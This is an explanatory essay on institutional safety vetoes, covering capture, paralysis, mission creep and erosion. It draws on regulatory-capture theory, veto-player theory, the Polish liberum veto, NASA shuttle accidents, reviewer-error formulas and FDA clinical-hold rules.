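# Designing narrow safety vetoes that resist capture and paralysis

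## What a safety veto is and how it fails

A safety veto is a power to stop or delay a decision, but only on stated safety grounds. A drug regulator has one if it can halt a trial because patients are developing liver damage. An airline engineer has one if they can ground a plane over a cracked part but not over the price of fuel. Organisations create these powers because the people running a project usually gain from finishing it, while much of the danger may fall on others.

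The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can impose a clinical hold, which bars a drug trial from starting or continuing. US institutional review boards (IRBs) must approve research on human subjects before it begins. At the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, a member of the group that gives final review can take a blocking position called a DISCUSS. Product standards committees, on which manufacturers often sit, decide what equipment must withstand, and their votes can keep a design off the market. AI companies have started to create their own vetoes. For example, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of OpenAI's nonprofit board can require safety measures or halt a release.

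A decision-maker can ignore an adviser's warning, but a safety veto binds until its holder lifts it or someone with the authority sets it aside. A veto also differs from a licensing requirement, because people can act without prior approval until the veto holder stops them. The FDA has both powers, since a company needs its approval to sell a new drug, and the agency can interrupt a trial with a clinical hold. An IRB is strictly a licensing body, but its refusals work much like vetoes.

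The holder of a general veto can use it for any reason. A US president may reject a bill because it is expensive or because an enemy sponsored it. A power to dismiss managers applies to people rather than decisions, so a board that can only fire the chief executive cannot easily delay one product by three weeks. Firing is so drastic that the board will probably tolerate a good deal of risk before doing it, and the managers know that.

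### The parts of a veto

Every safety veto has eight parts, whether or not anyone wrote them down. An invented harbour can illustrate them. Several competing ferry companies use the harbour, and its safety officer has the authority to hold a ship in port.

| Part | What it settles | In the harbour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Triggering event | When the holder gets a chance to object | A company files a sailing plan |
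| Grounds | Which reasons count | Danger of death or injury to people on board |
| Holder | Who may object | The safety officer |
| Burden of proof | Who has to show what | The officer must point to a specific danger |
| Clock | How long the holder has, and how long a block lasts | Four hours to object; a hold lapses after two days unless the officer renews it |
| Default rule | What happens if the holder says nothing before the deadline | The ship sails |
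| Override | Who may set a block aside, and how | The harbour board, by a two-thirds vote with written reasons |
| Record | What the holder writes down, and who may read it | A public log of every hold and its outcome |

Reversing the burden of proof and the default rule turns a safety veto into a licensing scheme, even if the officer's title and the grounds for a veto stay the same. The company then has to prove the trip safe, and the ship stays in port unless the officer approves the trip.

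### Four ways to fail

Any veto holder will sometimes let an unsafe proposal go ahead (a false pass) or stop a safe one (a false block). A few errors of each kind are unavoidable, and it takes more persistent failures to ruin the institution.

**Capture** means that the veto holder comes to serve an interested party. For example, the largest ferry company might hint to the officer at a well-paid job after retirement. The officer then starts to pass the company's overloaded ships, or holds a rival's new catamaran for tests that no older ship had to take.

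**Paralysis** occurs when blocks or delays become so frequent or long that safe, worthwhile activity stops. Suppose an officer can stop ships from sailing to an island, and newspapers blame the officer for every accident but never for a cancelled sailing. The officer then holds ships whenever the wind rises, and the islanders run short of medicine.

**Mission creep** is the gradual spread of the veto to purposes outside its grounds. For example, residents complain about engine noise, and the sympathetic officer starts holding loud ships in port, at first using crew fatigue as a pretext and later without one.

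**Erosion** is the gradual loss of the veto's force through bypass, redefinition, lack of information or disuse. The companies relabel their riskiest night trips "repositioning voyages", which need no sailing plan, so the officer still has every formal power but no longer hears about those trips.

These failures are hard to prevent together because the usual cure for one tends to make another worse. An easy override keeps the islanders supplied, but it lets a company that cannot win over the officer lobby the harbour board instead. If ships may sail after four hours of silence, a company has a reason to file a very long plan late on a Friday. Limiting the grounds for a veto to, say, weather, loading and steering stops the officer from policing noise, but it also leaves the officer powerless when the first battery ferry arrives with cells that can catch fire. An officer with no ties to shipping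 is harder to capture but knows less about ships, and so may either believe whatever the companies report or hold anything unfamiliar.

Adding veto holders makes it harder to get an unsafe ship released but easier to get a safe one held. If any one of three officers can hold a ship, a company that wants an unsafe ship to sail must win over all three, while a company that wants to keep a rival's ship in port needs to win over only one.

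### What counts as capture

The modern theory of capture starts with *The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 article by George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. ProMarket (2021) traces his reasoning to another economist, Mancur Olson. A compact group of producers can organise, lobby and reward politicians, while unorganised consumers mostly cannot.

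Stigler expected industries to want barriers to entry more than cash subsidies, because established firms would have to share a subsidy with every newcomer it attracted. His examples include the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines and had not let a new trunk line start since its creation in 1938.

Stigler's study of truck weights is closer to a safety veto, because the rule had a respectable purpose: heavy trucks damage roads. By the early 1930s every US state limited the size and weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds for a truck that served one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds for one that served two or more and so competed with the railroad, even though stopping at a second station does no extra damage to the road. Comparing the states, Stigler found that limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where the average rail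 haul was longer (trucks threatened railroads mainly on short hauls) and where the roads were better. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Honest legislators would also allow heavier trucks on better roads, and the effect of road quality was clear for four-wheel trucks. For six-wheel trucks it was too weak to distinguish from chance, while the effect of rail hauls was not. Both a genuine public purpose and a private interest seem to have shaped the limits, so the study supports a weaker claim than Stigler's slogan.

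A critic in ProMarket makes the same objection to the slogan, listing overclaiming as the article's first weakness and singling out the words "as a rule". The economist Sam Peltzman kept a softer form of Stigler's insight. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports that even rules that do good on balance can hurt competition, since large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can. A safety veto may thus favour big firms even if nobody has captured its holder.

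This is why a list of winners does little to prove capture. Nearly any rule makes someone better off. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that anyone alleging capture should give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could refute, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry, and show that the industry intended the move and did enough to cause an appreciable part of it. In the harbour, a string of holds on the catamaran would justify suspicion, but a finding of capture would also need the job offer, or something like it, and a reason to think the tests unnecessary.

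Carpenter and Moss apply this standard to a letter that capture theorists often cite. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president to keep the new Interstate Commerce Commission, since it would come to see things as the railroads did. The letter sounds damning, but it records one interested man's prediction, not the commission's conduct. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to a proven case of capture, but even there they find the evidence of industry action elusive. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition exceptionally demanding, mostly because the public interest is hard to identify.

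In practice, a narrow veto eases that difficulty. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests deriving the public interest from the statutes Congress has passed. Written grounds for a veto can serve the same purpose. If the record is good enough, an outsider can compare each decision to block or pass with those grounds. The high standard also matters more to someone who wants to abolish an existing body, who ought to have proof of capture. Someone drafting a charter can guard against capture that is merely plausible.

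Carpenter and Moss make two distinctions that help in choosing a remedy. In entry-barrier capture, firms use regulation against competitors, as with the catamaran. In corrosive capture, they weaken the rules or their enforcement, as with the overloaded ships. Carpenter and Moss think corrosive capture accounts for most of the recent alarm about capture. They also separate strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement, from weak capture, where special interests reduce the benefits but the public still gains. They suspect that weak capture is common. If so, finding some industry influence over a safety veto is usually a reason to repair the veto.

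### Why each added veto can shrink the possible

The political scientist George Tsebelis sets out a theory of paralysis in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000). He defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. He assumes that each player has a favourite outcome and accepts any change that lands closer to it than the status quo. The changes that every player accepts form the "winset" of the status quo. When the winset is small, large changes are impossible.

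A line of numbers shows how this works. Let the harbour consider extra daily sailings, starting from none. A player whose favourite number is x will accept anything between 0 and 2x. If the ferry company wants 10 extra sailings and the town council wants 4, the company accepts anything up to 20 and the council anything up to 8, so the winset runs from 0 to 8. Now give vetoes to other people:

- A hotel owner who wants 7 accepts anything up to 14. The winset stays at 0 to 8, because the council was already the tighter constraint. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed".
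- A resident who wants 1 accepts anything up to 2, and the winset shrinks to 0 to 2.
- A resident who wants one sailing fewer than today rejects every increase, and the winset is empty.

Adding a veto player can shrink the winset or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it. The winset's size depends on the distance between the players as well as their number.

A committee that decides by majority behaves roughly like one veto player, but if each member can block alone, each is a separate player. Tsebelis gives the example of the European Union, whose Council of Ministers in effect required unanimity until the Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting. Hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and the single market was complete within five years.

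In Tsebelis's model, veto players block whatever they dislike. The holder of a safety veto should keep to safety grounds and remove only unsafe options from the winset, the set of options that can replace the status quo. If the holder starts judging noise or price, the harbour has gained a full veto player that nobody decided to add. The model fits vetoes on new proposals better than orders to stop existing activities, because those orders change the status quo. Tsebelis declines to call stability good or bad. Vetoing the replacement for a leaky old ferry, for example, keeps the leaky one in service, so the value of stability depends on whether the status quo deserves protecting.

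### A veto without limits: the liberum veto

The Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth was the extreme case. From the middle of the seventeenth century, any single member of its parliament, the Sejm, could end the session and void everything passed in it, for any reason. The famous objection of 1652 was fairly modest, a refusal by the deputy Władysław Siciński to let the Sejm sit beyond its legal time limit. By 1688 an objection had ended a Sejm before proceedings began. Russia and Prussia learned to bribe deputies and needed only one to block a reform, so the veto produced both paralysis and capture.

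Historians disagree about how much the liberum veto contributed to the Commonwealth's ruin. Władysław Konopczyński condemned it in 1918 as a constitutional anomaly, and Lewandowska-Malec (2025), in *Uwagi na marginesie książki Michała Zbigniewa Dankowskiego Liberum veto*, writes that Polish schools taught history in that spirit for a century, although later scholars tried to soften the verdict. She stresses that the great majority of Sejms before 1652 ended successfully under a custom of general consent, through mediation and the postponement of disputes. She argues that this custom did not imply a one-man veto. The dissertation *The Curious evolution of the "liberum veto"* (2012) finds that republicans first embraced the veto against a king intent on illegal reforms, and that their opponents soon used it for selfish ends.

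Of about 150 Sejms between 1573 and 1763, 53 passed no legislation, and the historian Jacek Jędruch attributes 32 of those failures to the veto. The damage was heaviest towards the end, when only one session passed legislation in the three decades around the reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763. Foreign armies also mattered, and a reviewer in Reviews in History thinks the reforms of 1788–92 might have restored the state had it not been for its neighbours. The veto seems to have crippled lawmaking and given hostile powers an easy way to keep it crippled, but it is much harder to know whether the Commonwealth would have survived without it.

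The liberum veto was hard to remove, partly because nobles saw it as the guarantee of their liberty. Lukowski (2012), in *'Machines of Government'*, describes the veto as a simple device and the proposals to replace it as more or less complex, since each had to protect noble freedoms by other means. Meanwhile, politicians avoided the veto by holding confederated sessions of the Sejm, where it did not apply. One such session abolished the veto in 1791.

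## Deciding whether to grant a veto and how many must agree to block

A veto can be as hard to remove as the liberum veto was, so anyone who wants one should first check whether a weaker tool would be enough.

### Weaker tools

The harbour has at least four alternatives to a veto. The safety officer could advise a company that its ship is overloaded. A disclosure rule could make the company post each ship's load on the quay, so that worried passengers can stay ashore. A liability rule could make the company pay victims after an accident. An insurer that expects to pay those claims can charge more for a badly run ship. All four leave the decision to sail with the company, which usually knows most about the ship.

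Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four factors for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the victims would sue, and what the system costs to run. A ferry company's knowledge of its own ships favours liability. So does cost, because a court hears only the cases in which something went wrong, while a safety officer has to read every sailing plan. The other two factors can favour regulation, because a company worth £5 million can lose at most that amount even if 300 people drown, and victims cannot sue if they never learn what made them ill.

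Insurance closes only part of this gap. Liability puts financial risk on potential injurers, as Shavell notes in a survey of accident law, and many of them will want insurance against it. The insurer then has a reason to inspect the ships, but it has no financial stake in losses above the policy limit. Disclosure is limited in a different way because it depends on readers who can act on it. Passengers can stay ashore, but people who live beside the fuel dock cannot easily move.

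These tools can also work alongside a veto. In Shavell's formal model, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, neither liability nor regulation alone produces the right amount of care. The regulator lacks perfect information, and injurers who may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay have too little reason to be careful. Using both is generally better, so a company that gets a project past a veto holder should normally remain liable for any harm the project causes.

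A veto becomes the better tool when the possible harm is large, hard to reverse and visible beforehand to someone who lacks the power to stop it. A large harm can exceed what the injurer can pay, and an irreversible one can't be corrected after the fact. If nobody can see the danger beforehand, a veto holder will block safe and unsafe projects at about the same rate, so the veto will stop some projects without making the rest safer on average.

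### Warnings without power at NASA

The launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 met all three conditions. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised NASA, the US space agency, not to launch below 53°F. NASA questioned the advice. The engineers had no veto, and they had the burden of proving that a colder launch was unsafe. They could not prove it, so Thiokol's managers withdrew the objection. The shuttle launched, and all seven people on board died.

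The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which investigated the loss of a second shuttle, reports that NASA created a safety office in July 1986 but did not give its head the direct authority throughout the agency that the Challenger commission had asked for. Safety staff also still depended for funding on the programmes they monitored. Government auditors in 1990 and an assessment team in 1999 both found the safety organisation insufficiently independent. In 2002 a task force observed that NASA still had no truly independent safety function able to halt a critical part of a mission. It proposed requiring three "keys" to certify a shuttle for flight, one each for NASA, the contractor and an independent safety body, so that the safety body could stop any launch.

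Columbia broke up in February 2003. Foam had struck it during launch, and managers had declined to authorise pictures of the damage.

Seventeen years of advice had changed little, which is a good argument for a veto but does not prove that one would have saved Columbia. Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years, and the safety staff, like everyone else, had come to accept it. A safety body that shared their view would probably have approved the launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered the three-key plan imperfect but still wanted an independent body with the power to stop launch preparations or intervene after launch.

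The Board cited the Aerospace Corporation, a government-funded centre that verifies whether US Air Force rockets are ready to fly, as evidence that independent checks work. Those rockets failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial rockets. The checks probably helped, but the Air Force and commercial operators may also have differed in their rockets, budgets and willingness to wait.

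### Hierarchies, polyarchies and committees

Once a veto seems justified, its designer has to decide how many people can block and whether they must agree to do so. The economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two extreme arrangements in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). In a hierarchy, a proposal needs approval at every level, so any level can stop it. In a polyarchy, any unit can approve a proposal alone, so it fails only if every unit rejects it. A hierarchy therefore produces fewer false passes and more false blocks than a polyarchy with the same reviewers. Their *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) added the cases in between, where a committee needs a fixed number of approvals.

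The political scientist Larry Heimann studied the same trade-off in government agencies. Martin Landau had earlier applied to public administration the engineering idea of redundancy, in which spare components keep a system working when one fails. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended Landau's work to cover both kinds of error and applied it to NASA before and after the accident. For NASA, a false pass is launching a shuttle that should have stayed on the ground, and a false block is cancelling a sound launch. Requiring a second office to agree to each launch reduces false passes but causes more false blocks. Letting either office approve a launch alone has the opposite effects. Advice to add redundancy is therefore incomplete unless it identifies which error the redundancy should prevent.

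In *The control of the use of beneficial but potentially dangerous technologies*, Heimann extends the comparison to the FDA's handling of drugs, particularly AIDS therapies. Politicians want such agencies to prevent major accidents without holding up valuable technology. Heimann studies these political incentives as well as the agencies' structure, because officials' errors depend on both.

### The formulas

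Suppose that each reviewer flags an unsafe proposal with probability *s* and a safe one with probability *f*, and that *n* reviewers judge independently. If any one of them can block, an unsafe proposal passes only when all of them miss it, and a safe one survives only when none of them flags it:

- Chance that an unsafe proposal passes: (1 − *s*)ⁿ
- Chance that a safe proposal is blocked: 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

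If at least *k* of the *n* must agree to block, the chances come from adding up the possible numbers of flags. C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* reviewers out of *n*:

- Chance that an unsafe proposal passes: the sum of C(*n*, *i*) × *s*ⁱ × (1 − *s*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for *i* from 0 to *k* − 1
- Chance that a safe proposal is blocked: the sum of C(*n*, *i*) × *f*ⁱ × (1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for *i* from *k* to *n*

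Sah and Stiglitz count approvals rather than objections, so they would describe a five-member committee that any two members can block as one that needs four approvals. The meanings of "Type I" and "Type II" also vary in this literature. Sah and Stiglitz call a false block a Type I error, but critics of the FDA often use that name for a false pass.

### Forty proposals a year

Imagine an organisation that considers 40 proposals a year, of which 4 are unsafe. Each reviewer flags 80% of unsafe proposals and 10% of safe ones.

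| Rule | False passes a year | False blocks a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No veto | 4 | 0 |
| One reviewer | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Three reviewers, any one can block | 0.03 | 9.8 |
| Three reviewers, two must agree | 0.42 | 1.0 |
| Three reviewers, all must agree | 1.95 | 0.04 |

Under the any-one rule, an unsafe proposal passes only if all three reviewers miss it, which has probability 0.2³, or 0.8%, so on average about 0.03 of the 4 unsafe proposals pass. A safe proposal gets past all three with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%, so the rule blocks 27.1% of the 36 safe proposals, or about 9.8. When two must agree, the rule blocks 89.6% of unsafe proposals and 2.8% of safe ones, which gives an average of 0.42 false passes and 1.0 false blocks.

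A two-of-three rule does better than a single reviewer on both counts. It takes more work, but less than three times as much if the third reviewer looks only at proposals on which the first two disagree. They would disagree on about 8 of the 40, for a total of about 88 reviews rather than 120. This adds some delay because the third review has to wait for the other two.

Choosing between two-of-three and the any-one rule is harder, because each produces fewer errors of one kind. The any-one rule prevents 0.384 more false passes a year than two-of-three but causes 8.748 more false blocks. That is about 22.8 extra false blocks for each extra false pass prevented, so the any-one rule is better only if a false pass is more than about 23 times as harmful as a false block.

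The ratio is so high because the two rules differ only on proposals that exactly one reviewer flags. There are about nine of those a year, and a lone objector is right about 4% of the time. When exactly two reviewers object, they are right about 61% of the time. As a compromise, a charter can let a lone objection stop a proposal temporarily, then lapse unless someone else supports it.

Whether 23 is a high bar depends on how much harm a block does. If holding a ferry for an afternoon delays 200 people and a sinking would drown them, the ratio of the two harms is far above 23, and any officer should be able to hold the ship. If the proposal is a software update that engineers can withdraw within the hour, requiring two of three people to agree to a block looks better.

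The break-even ratio has a simple formula:

(safe proposals ÷ unsafe proposals) × (*f* ÷ *s*) × ((1 − *f*) ÷ (1 − *s*))ⁿ⁻¹

In the example this ratio is 9 × 0.125 × 4.5², or 22.8. It rises to about 99 if only one of the 40 proposals is unsafe, and falls to about 6 if 12 are. Sah and Stiglitz prove the general version, that a committee facing a worse mix of proposals should require more approvals, which means fewer objections should be enough to block a proposal.

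With *n* set to 1, the same formula compares one reviewer's veto with no veto, ignoring the resources the review uses. The veto is worth having if a false pass is more than 1.1 times as harmful as a false block. If only one proposal in a thousand is unsafe, that threshold rises to about 125 times. A veto against a rare danger is therefore justified only if the danger is very serious or the reviewer is very good at telling safe proposals from unsafe ones.

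If the committee grows but any one member can still block, it can reject many more safe proposals. With nine reviewers, the organisation would lose about 22 of its 36 safe proposals each year. The reviewers here all want the same thing, so these losses come from their mistakes, whereas Tsebelis's extra veto players shrink the winset because they want different things. Sah and Stiglitz find that the best number of required approvals rises with committee size, but more slowly. For reviewers who are equally prone to both errors, the number of objections needed to block should rise by about one for every two members added.

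### When reviewers make the same mistake

All these figures are for reviewers who err independently. If the reviewers always make the same mistakes, three are no better than one, and every voting rule gives 0.8 false passes and 3.6 false blocks.

Partial overlap can be worse than that. Suppose three reviewers rely on the same company test report, which omits a dangerous result. They will all miss the danger, but each will still have different unfounded worries about safe proposals. If they share every miss but no false alarms, the any-one rule gives 0.8 false passes and 9.8 false blocks, so tripling the number of reviewers adds false blocks without catching any more dangerous proposals.

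The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted by Farnam Street on guarding nuclear sites, warns that "independence in theory (or in design) is not necessarily independence in fact". Downer (2009), in *When failure is an option*, argues that aviation regulators predict the effects of redundancy imperfectly because of the assumptions they make about it. NASA's flight readiness review was supposed to be an independent check, but the shuttle programme controlled both the engineering and the safety work behind it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that additional protective layers are not always the best choice. Giving reviewers different sources of information, and asking each for a written judgement before they confer, should help more than adding a fourth reviewer who reads the same file.

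Reviewers may also work less hard because they trust one another to catch problems. Sah and Stiglitz show that committee members will follow their own judgement under any voting rule, provided that each approves at least half of good projects and at most half of bad ones, and doesn't approve exactly half of both. The reviewers in the example easily meet this condition. But the proof only compares members who follow their judgement with members who reverse it, so it doesn't cover a member who stops reading and approves everything.

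The any-one rule tolerates much of this slackness. Each reviewer's detection rate could fall from 80% to about 42% before the three together missed as many unsafe proposals as one diligent reviewer. Under a two-of-three rule, they would miss that many once each reviewer's rate fell to about 71%.

### Which way reviewers lean

Reviewers can choose how readily to flag proposals. Stricter reviewers catch more unsafe proposals but also stop more safe ones. Critics of the FDA have long argued that blame pushes its reviewers towards strictness. The Cato Institute (2016), a libertarian think tank, describes wrongful delays as "usually a media non-event". Drug companies rarely protest loudly, because they do not want to antagonise the agency or alarm investors, and most patients whom a delayed drug would have saved never find out. A wrongful approval, such as that of thalidomide in Europe, angers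 the press, politicians and the public.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014) similarly argue that the FDA gives too much weight to harms it causes by acting compared with harms it causes by failing to act, and that its wish to avoid blame makes this worse. *Drug Evaluations* also describes US drug testing as largely ignoring what is lost by rejecting good drugs. Henry Miller led the FDA team that reviewed genetically engineered insulin in the early 1980s. In an account quoted in *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, he recalls that his team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years, but his supervisor refused to sign.

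The argument is plausible, but much of this evidence comes from people who want a less restrictive FDA, and one supervisor's reluctance doesn't show how common the problem is. Counting errors isn't enough either. The any-one rule in the example produces about 300 false blocks for every false pass, but it is still the right rule if a false pass is harmful enough. To prove a bias, critics have to show that reviewers fear false passes more than the likely harm warrants.

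The AIDS epidemic put the opposite pressure on the FDA, to make drugs available sooner. People with a fatal disease knew which drugs they were waiting for, and they organised. *New Rules for New Drugs* (Edgar and Rothman, 1990) describes a new "willingness to try any drug with the whisper of a chance", and a campaign against both the FDA and the IRBs that stood between patients and treatments. The agency made limited changes. An earlier Cato Institute paper complains that the reforms covered AIDS and other life-threatening illnesses rather than drug approval in general, and mostly formalised exceptions that the FDA had allowed for years. Patients harmed by delay can evidently influence a regulator once the public notices them, but those with less dramatic diseases may still be overlooked.

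Schedule pressure at NASA encouraged false passes, in which unsafe launches are approved, even without a campaign by outsiders. Before the Challenger accident, the agency was trying to reach 24 launches a year, and before the Columbia accident, it had a space station to finish. Late launches embarrassed managers immediately, while reduced safety margins went unnoticed until a shuttle was lost.

Reviewers seem to avoid whichever error would upset the people who can hurt them, so they do not always lean towards blocking. Drug companies do not employ the FDA's reviewers, but NASA's safety staff got their budgets from the programmes they might have delayed. Two agencies are weak evidence for a general rule, but a designer should probably expect outside reviewers to block too much and in-house reviewers to approve too much.

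The number of votes needed to block can offset some of this. Suppose fear of blame leads each of the three reviewers to flag 95% of unsafe proposals and 30% of safe ones. If any one can block, they will stop about 24 of the 36 safe proposals. If two must agree, they will stop about 8 and still let through only 0.03 unsafe proposals a year. Suppose instead that managers pressure the reviewers, who then flag only 50% of unsafe proposals and 2% of safe ones. Requiring two votes lets through 2 of the 4 unsafe proposals, while letting any one reviewer block lets through 0.5 but stops about 2 safe ones. The case for letting each reviewer block alone is therefore strongest when the reviewers are in-house and depend on the project's managers for their pay.

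## Limiting the grounds and the time (clinical holds on drug trials)

Changing the number of votes can reduce false blocks. A charter can also list the only reasons that justify a block and set deadlines for the veto holder. The FDA's clinical hold limits the grounds and sets deadlines, and the agency has used it under much the same written rules since 1987.

The rules apply to anyone who wants to test an unapproved drug on people, usually a company or a university researcher. This "sponsor" files an investigational new drug application (IND), which covers the drug's manufacture, the animal tests and the planned trial. The IND is a request for an exemption from the US ban on shipping unapproved drugs across state lines. The FDA's drug centre reviews conventional drugs, and its biologics centre reviews products such as vaccines and gene therapies.

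### From application to hold

Under US federal regulations (eCFR), the FDA has 30 days to review a new investigational new drug application. If the agency does not respond in that time, the trial may start, provided an institutional review board has also approved it.

Specialists in manufacturing, toxicology and medicine read the application. If they find a problem that could justify a hold, they must first try to settle it with the sponsor, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. In the drug centre, only a division director can impose or lift a hold, according to the FDA's staff manual *IND Clinical Holds* (2018). The director sees both the reviewer's and the team leader's recommendations, and a team leader who disagrees with the reviewer should explain why in writing.

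The director can impose the hold by telephone, with a brief explanation. A letter must follow within 30 days, giving the specific reasons and the steps the sponsor has to take. Reviewers may add other criticisms but must label them as separate from the hold. Any comment without a hold order is only advice, which the sponsor can legally ignore.

If the trial has not begun, a hold means nobody gets the drug. If it is running, it can't enrol anyone new, and patients already taking the drug should stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

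A hold can also follow a sponsor's own decision to stop a trial. Gibney (2026), in *Gilead reveals partial clinical hold on 2 CAR-T cell therapy trials*, reports that the trials were on a voluntary pause before they went on partial hold. When a sponsor has stopped a trial for safety reasons, the FDA biologics centre's *Administrative Processing of Clinical Holds for Investigational New Drug Applications* (2026) lets staff skip the usual attempt to reach an agreement. Once the hold is in place, the company no longer decides when to restart.

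Many holds cover only part of the research on a drug. When the FDA was writing its 1987 rule, one commenter objected that a study with six investigators should not be halted because one was unqualified. The agency replied in its *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* that it would ordinarily hold only that investigator's study, and it changed the rule so that every order names the studies it covers. The FDA can also lift a hold in stages. It put two late-stage trials of a gene-editing drug from Intellia on hold in October 2025, and BioWorld's *FDA* reports that by late January 2026 the drug could move ahead for only one condition.

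To end a hold, the sponsor sends a "complete response" that addresses every deficiency in the hold letter. The FDA then has 30 days to lift or maintain the hold and give its reasons.

| Step | Time limit | If nobody acts in time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FDA reviews a new application | 30 days | The trial may start |
| FDA explains a hold in writing | 30 days | The hold continues |
| Sponsor answers the letter | None, but the FDA may declare the IND inactive after a year on hold | The hold continues |
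| FDA decides on a complete response | 30 days | The hold continues |

The FDA's own steps can therefore take 90 days, on top of however long the sponsor needs to fix the problem.

A sponsor that thinks the hold is wrong can ask for reconsideration, starting with the officials who reviewed the application. It may suggest outside experts, but the FDA decides whether to invite them. An ombudsman handles procedural complaints, such as unanswered letters. The agency once had a more formal appeal but dropped it, partly because companies had rarely used it successfully. Appeals are still rare. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* counts 239 sponsor responses to holds in fiscal 2025, but only seven FDA responses to major disputes of all kinds, down from 35 in fiscal 2020. Sponsors may find it quicker to fix a problem than to argue, or may be afraid of antagonising the agency.

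In 1987, one commenter asked for 48 hours' notice of a safety hold, and another wanted holds on other grounds to wait until the sponsor had exhausted its appeals. The FDA refused because it has only 30 days to assess a new trial and sponsors can change a running one without advance notice. The FDA can impose a temporary hold first and explain it later, but before ending an IND altogether it must normally propose the termination, give the sponsor 30 days to respond and offer a hearing.

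### What silence should mean

A trial can start if the FDA doesn't respond, but once the agency has imposed a hold, the trial stays stopped even if the agency misses its own deadline.

A short calculation shows why the switch makes sense. If a holder has to decide about a proposal that nobody has reviewed, letting it go ahead is the better guess when:

(harm of a false pass ÷ harm of a false block) < (safe proposals ÷ unsafe proposals)

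In the earlier example, with 36 safe proposals and 4 unsafe ones, the right-hand side is 9. The reviewer flags on average 3.6 of the safe proposals and 3.2 of the unsafe ones, so the ratio among flagged proposals falls to about 1.1. A flagged proposal should therefore stay blocked if a false pass is more than about 1.1 times as harmful as a false block.

By the same test, letting a drug trial start because the FDA hasn't responded within 30 days looks risky. In 2013 the agency's drug centre put about 9% of new applications on hold. If that is roughly the share with a serious problem, letting an unread application through is better only if wrongly allowing a trial is less than about ten times as harmful as wrongly blocking one. It may well be more harmful than that, since a bad trial can kill volunteers. The rule is tolerable because the drug centre's policy is to review every new application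 (IND) within the 30 days, so the default mainly forces the agency to decide on time.

The FDA reverses the default for emergency research on patients who cannot give informed consent. Those trials may not start without its written authorisation.

### The permitted grounds

Phase 1 trials are the first tests of a drug in people. The FDA can hold one for any of five reasons:

- Subjects face an "unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury".
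- The investigators are not qualified to run the trial.
- The brochure that informs investigators about the drug is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete.
- The application lacks information that the FDA needs to assess the risks.
- The trial concerns a life-threatening disease and excludes men or women who could have children, because the drug might harm their fertility or their future offspring.

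The risk of illness or injury is the broadest of these grounds. Manufacturing problems are not on the list, although they are the most common reason for holding a new application. The FDA explained in 1987 that they would count if they created an unreasonable and significant risk. The FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives two examples of such a risk, a potentially harmful impurity and a plan to give every subject the drug at the same time when it might cause a sudden reaction.

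A ground worded as an unreasonable risk of injury would also have covered the harbour's battery ferry, which a list of specific hazards missed. A closed list of grounds can cover new technology if it defines the harm without specifying the cause.

The missing-information ground puts part of the burden of proof on the sponsor. A trial may start by default, but only if the sponsor has supplied enough evidence for the FDA to judge it. Without this ground, a sponsor could avoid holds by testing less. It is also probably the easiest ground to apply too broadly, because a cautious reviewer can nearly always think of another useful animal study.

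The ground about excluded patients has little to do with danger, and the FDA can even use it to stop a trial for being too protective. The agency added it through public rulemaking, in *Clinical hold for products intended for life threatening conditions* (2000). In 2025 the biologics centre told its staff to consult another office before using it. Adding this ground made the hold less of a pure safety veto, though it was not mission creep, because the agency did it in public.

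### Whether a badly designed trial is unsafe

Phase 2 and 3 trials test whether a drug works, usually in larger groups. The FDA can hold them for any of the phase 1 reasons, or if the plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives".

Several commenters objected in 1987 that the FDA had no mandate to stop a study merely because it disliked the science. One wanted it to interrupt trials only when it had a well-founded concern for the subjects. Another argued that nobody can judge a study's safety without judging its scientific merit, and wanted the FDA to be able to stop phase 1 studies on scientific grounds too.

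The FDA kept the ground mainly because it would spare people the risks of a study with no scientific or regulatory value, and would save time by stopping trials that could never support a drug's approval.

The argument about risk concerns safety. A 1 in 1,000 chance of serious injury from a drug may be reasonable in a trial that could lead to a treatment, but not in one that cannot answer its research question. The argument about time does not concern safety, because a sponsor can decide for itself whether a trial is worth the money. The regulation does not require the FDA to show a particular danger before using the design ground, so the FDA can use it for either reason.

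The agency did limit its power to block trials over their design. It said it chose the word "clearly" to place a substantial burden on itself, and it did not make design a ground for blocking phase 1 trials, to avoid hindering early research. It accepted that some poor studies would go ahead as a result. A narrower veto could allow a block only where a design is too weak to justify the risk to participants.

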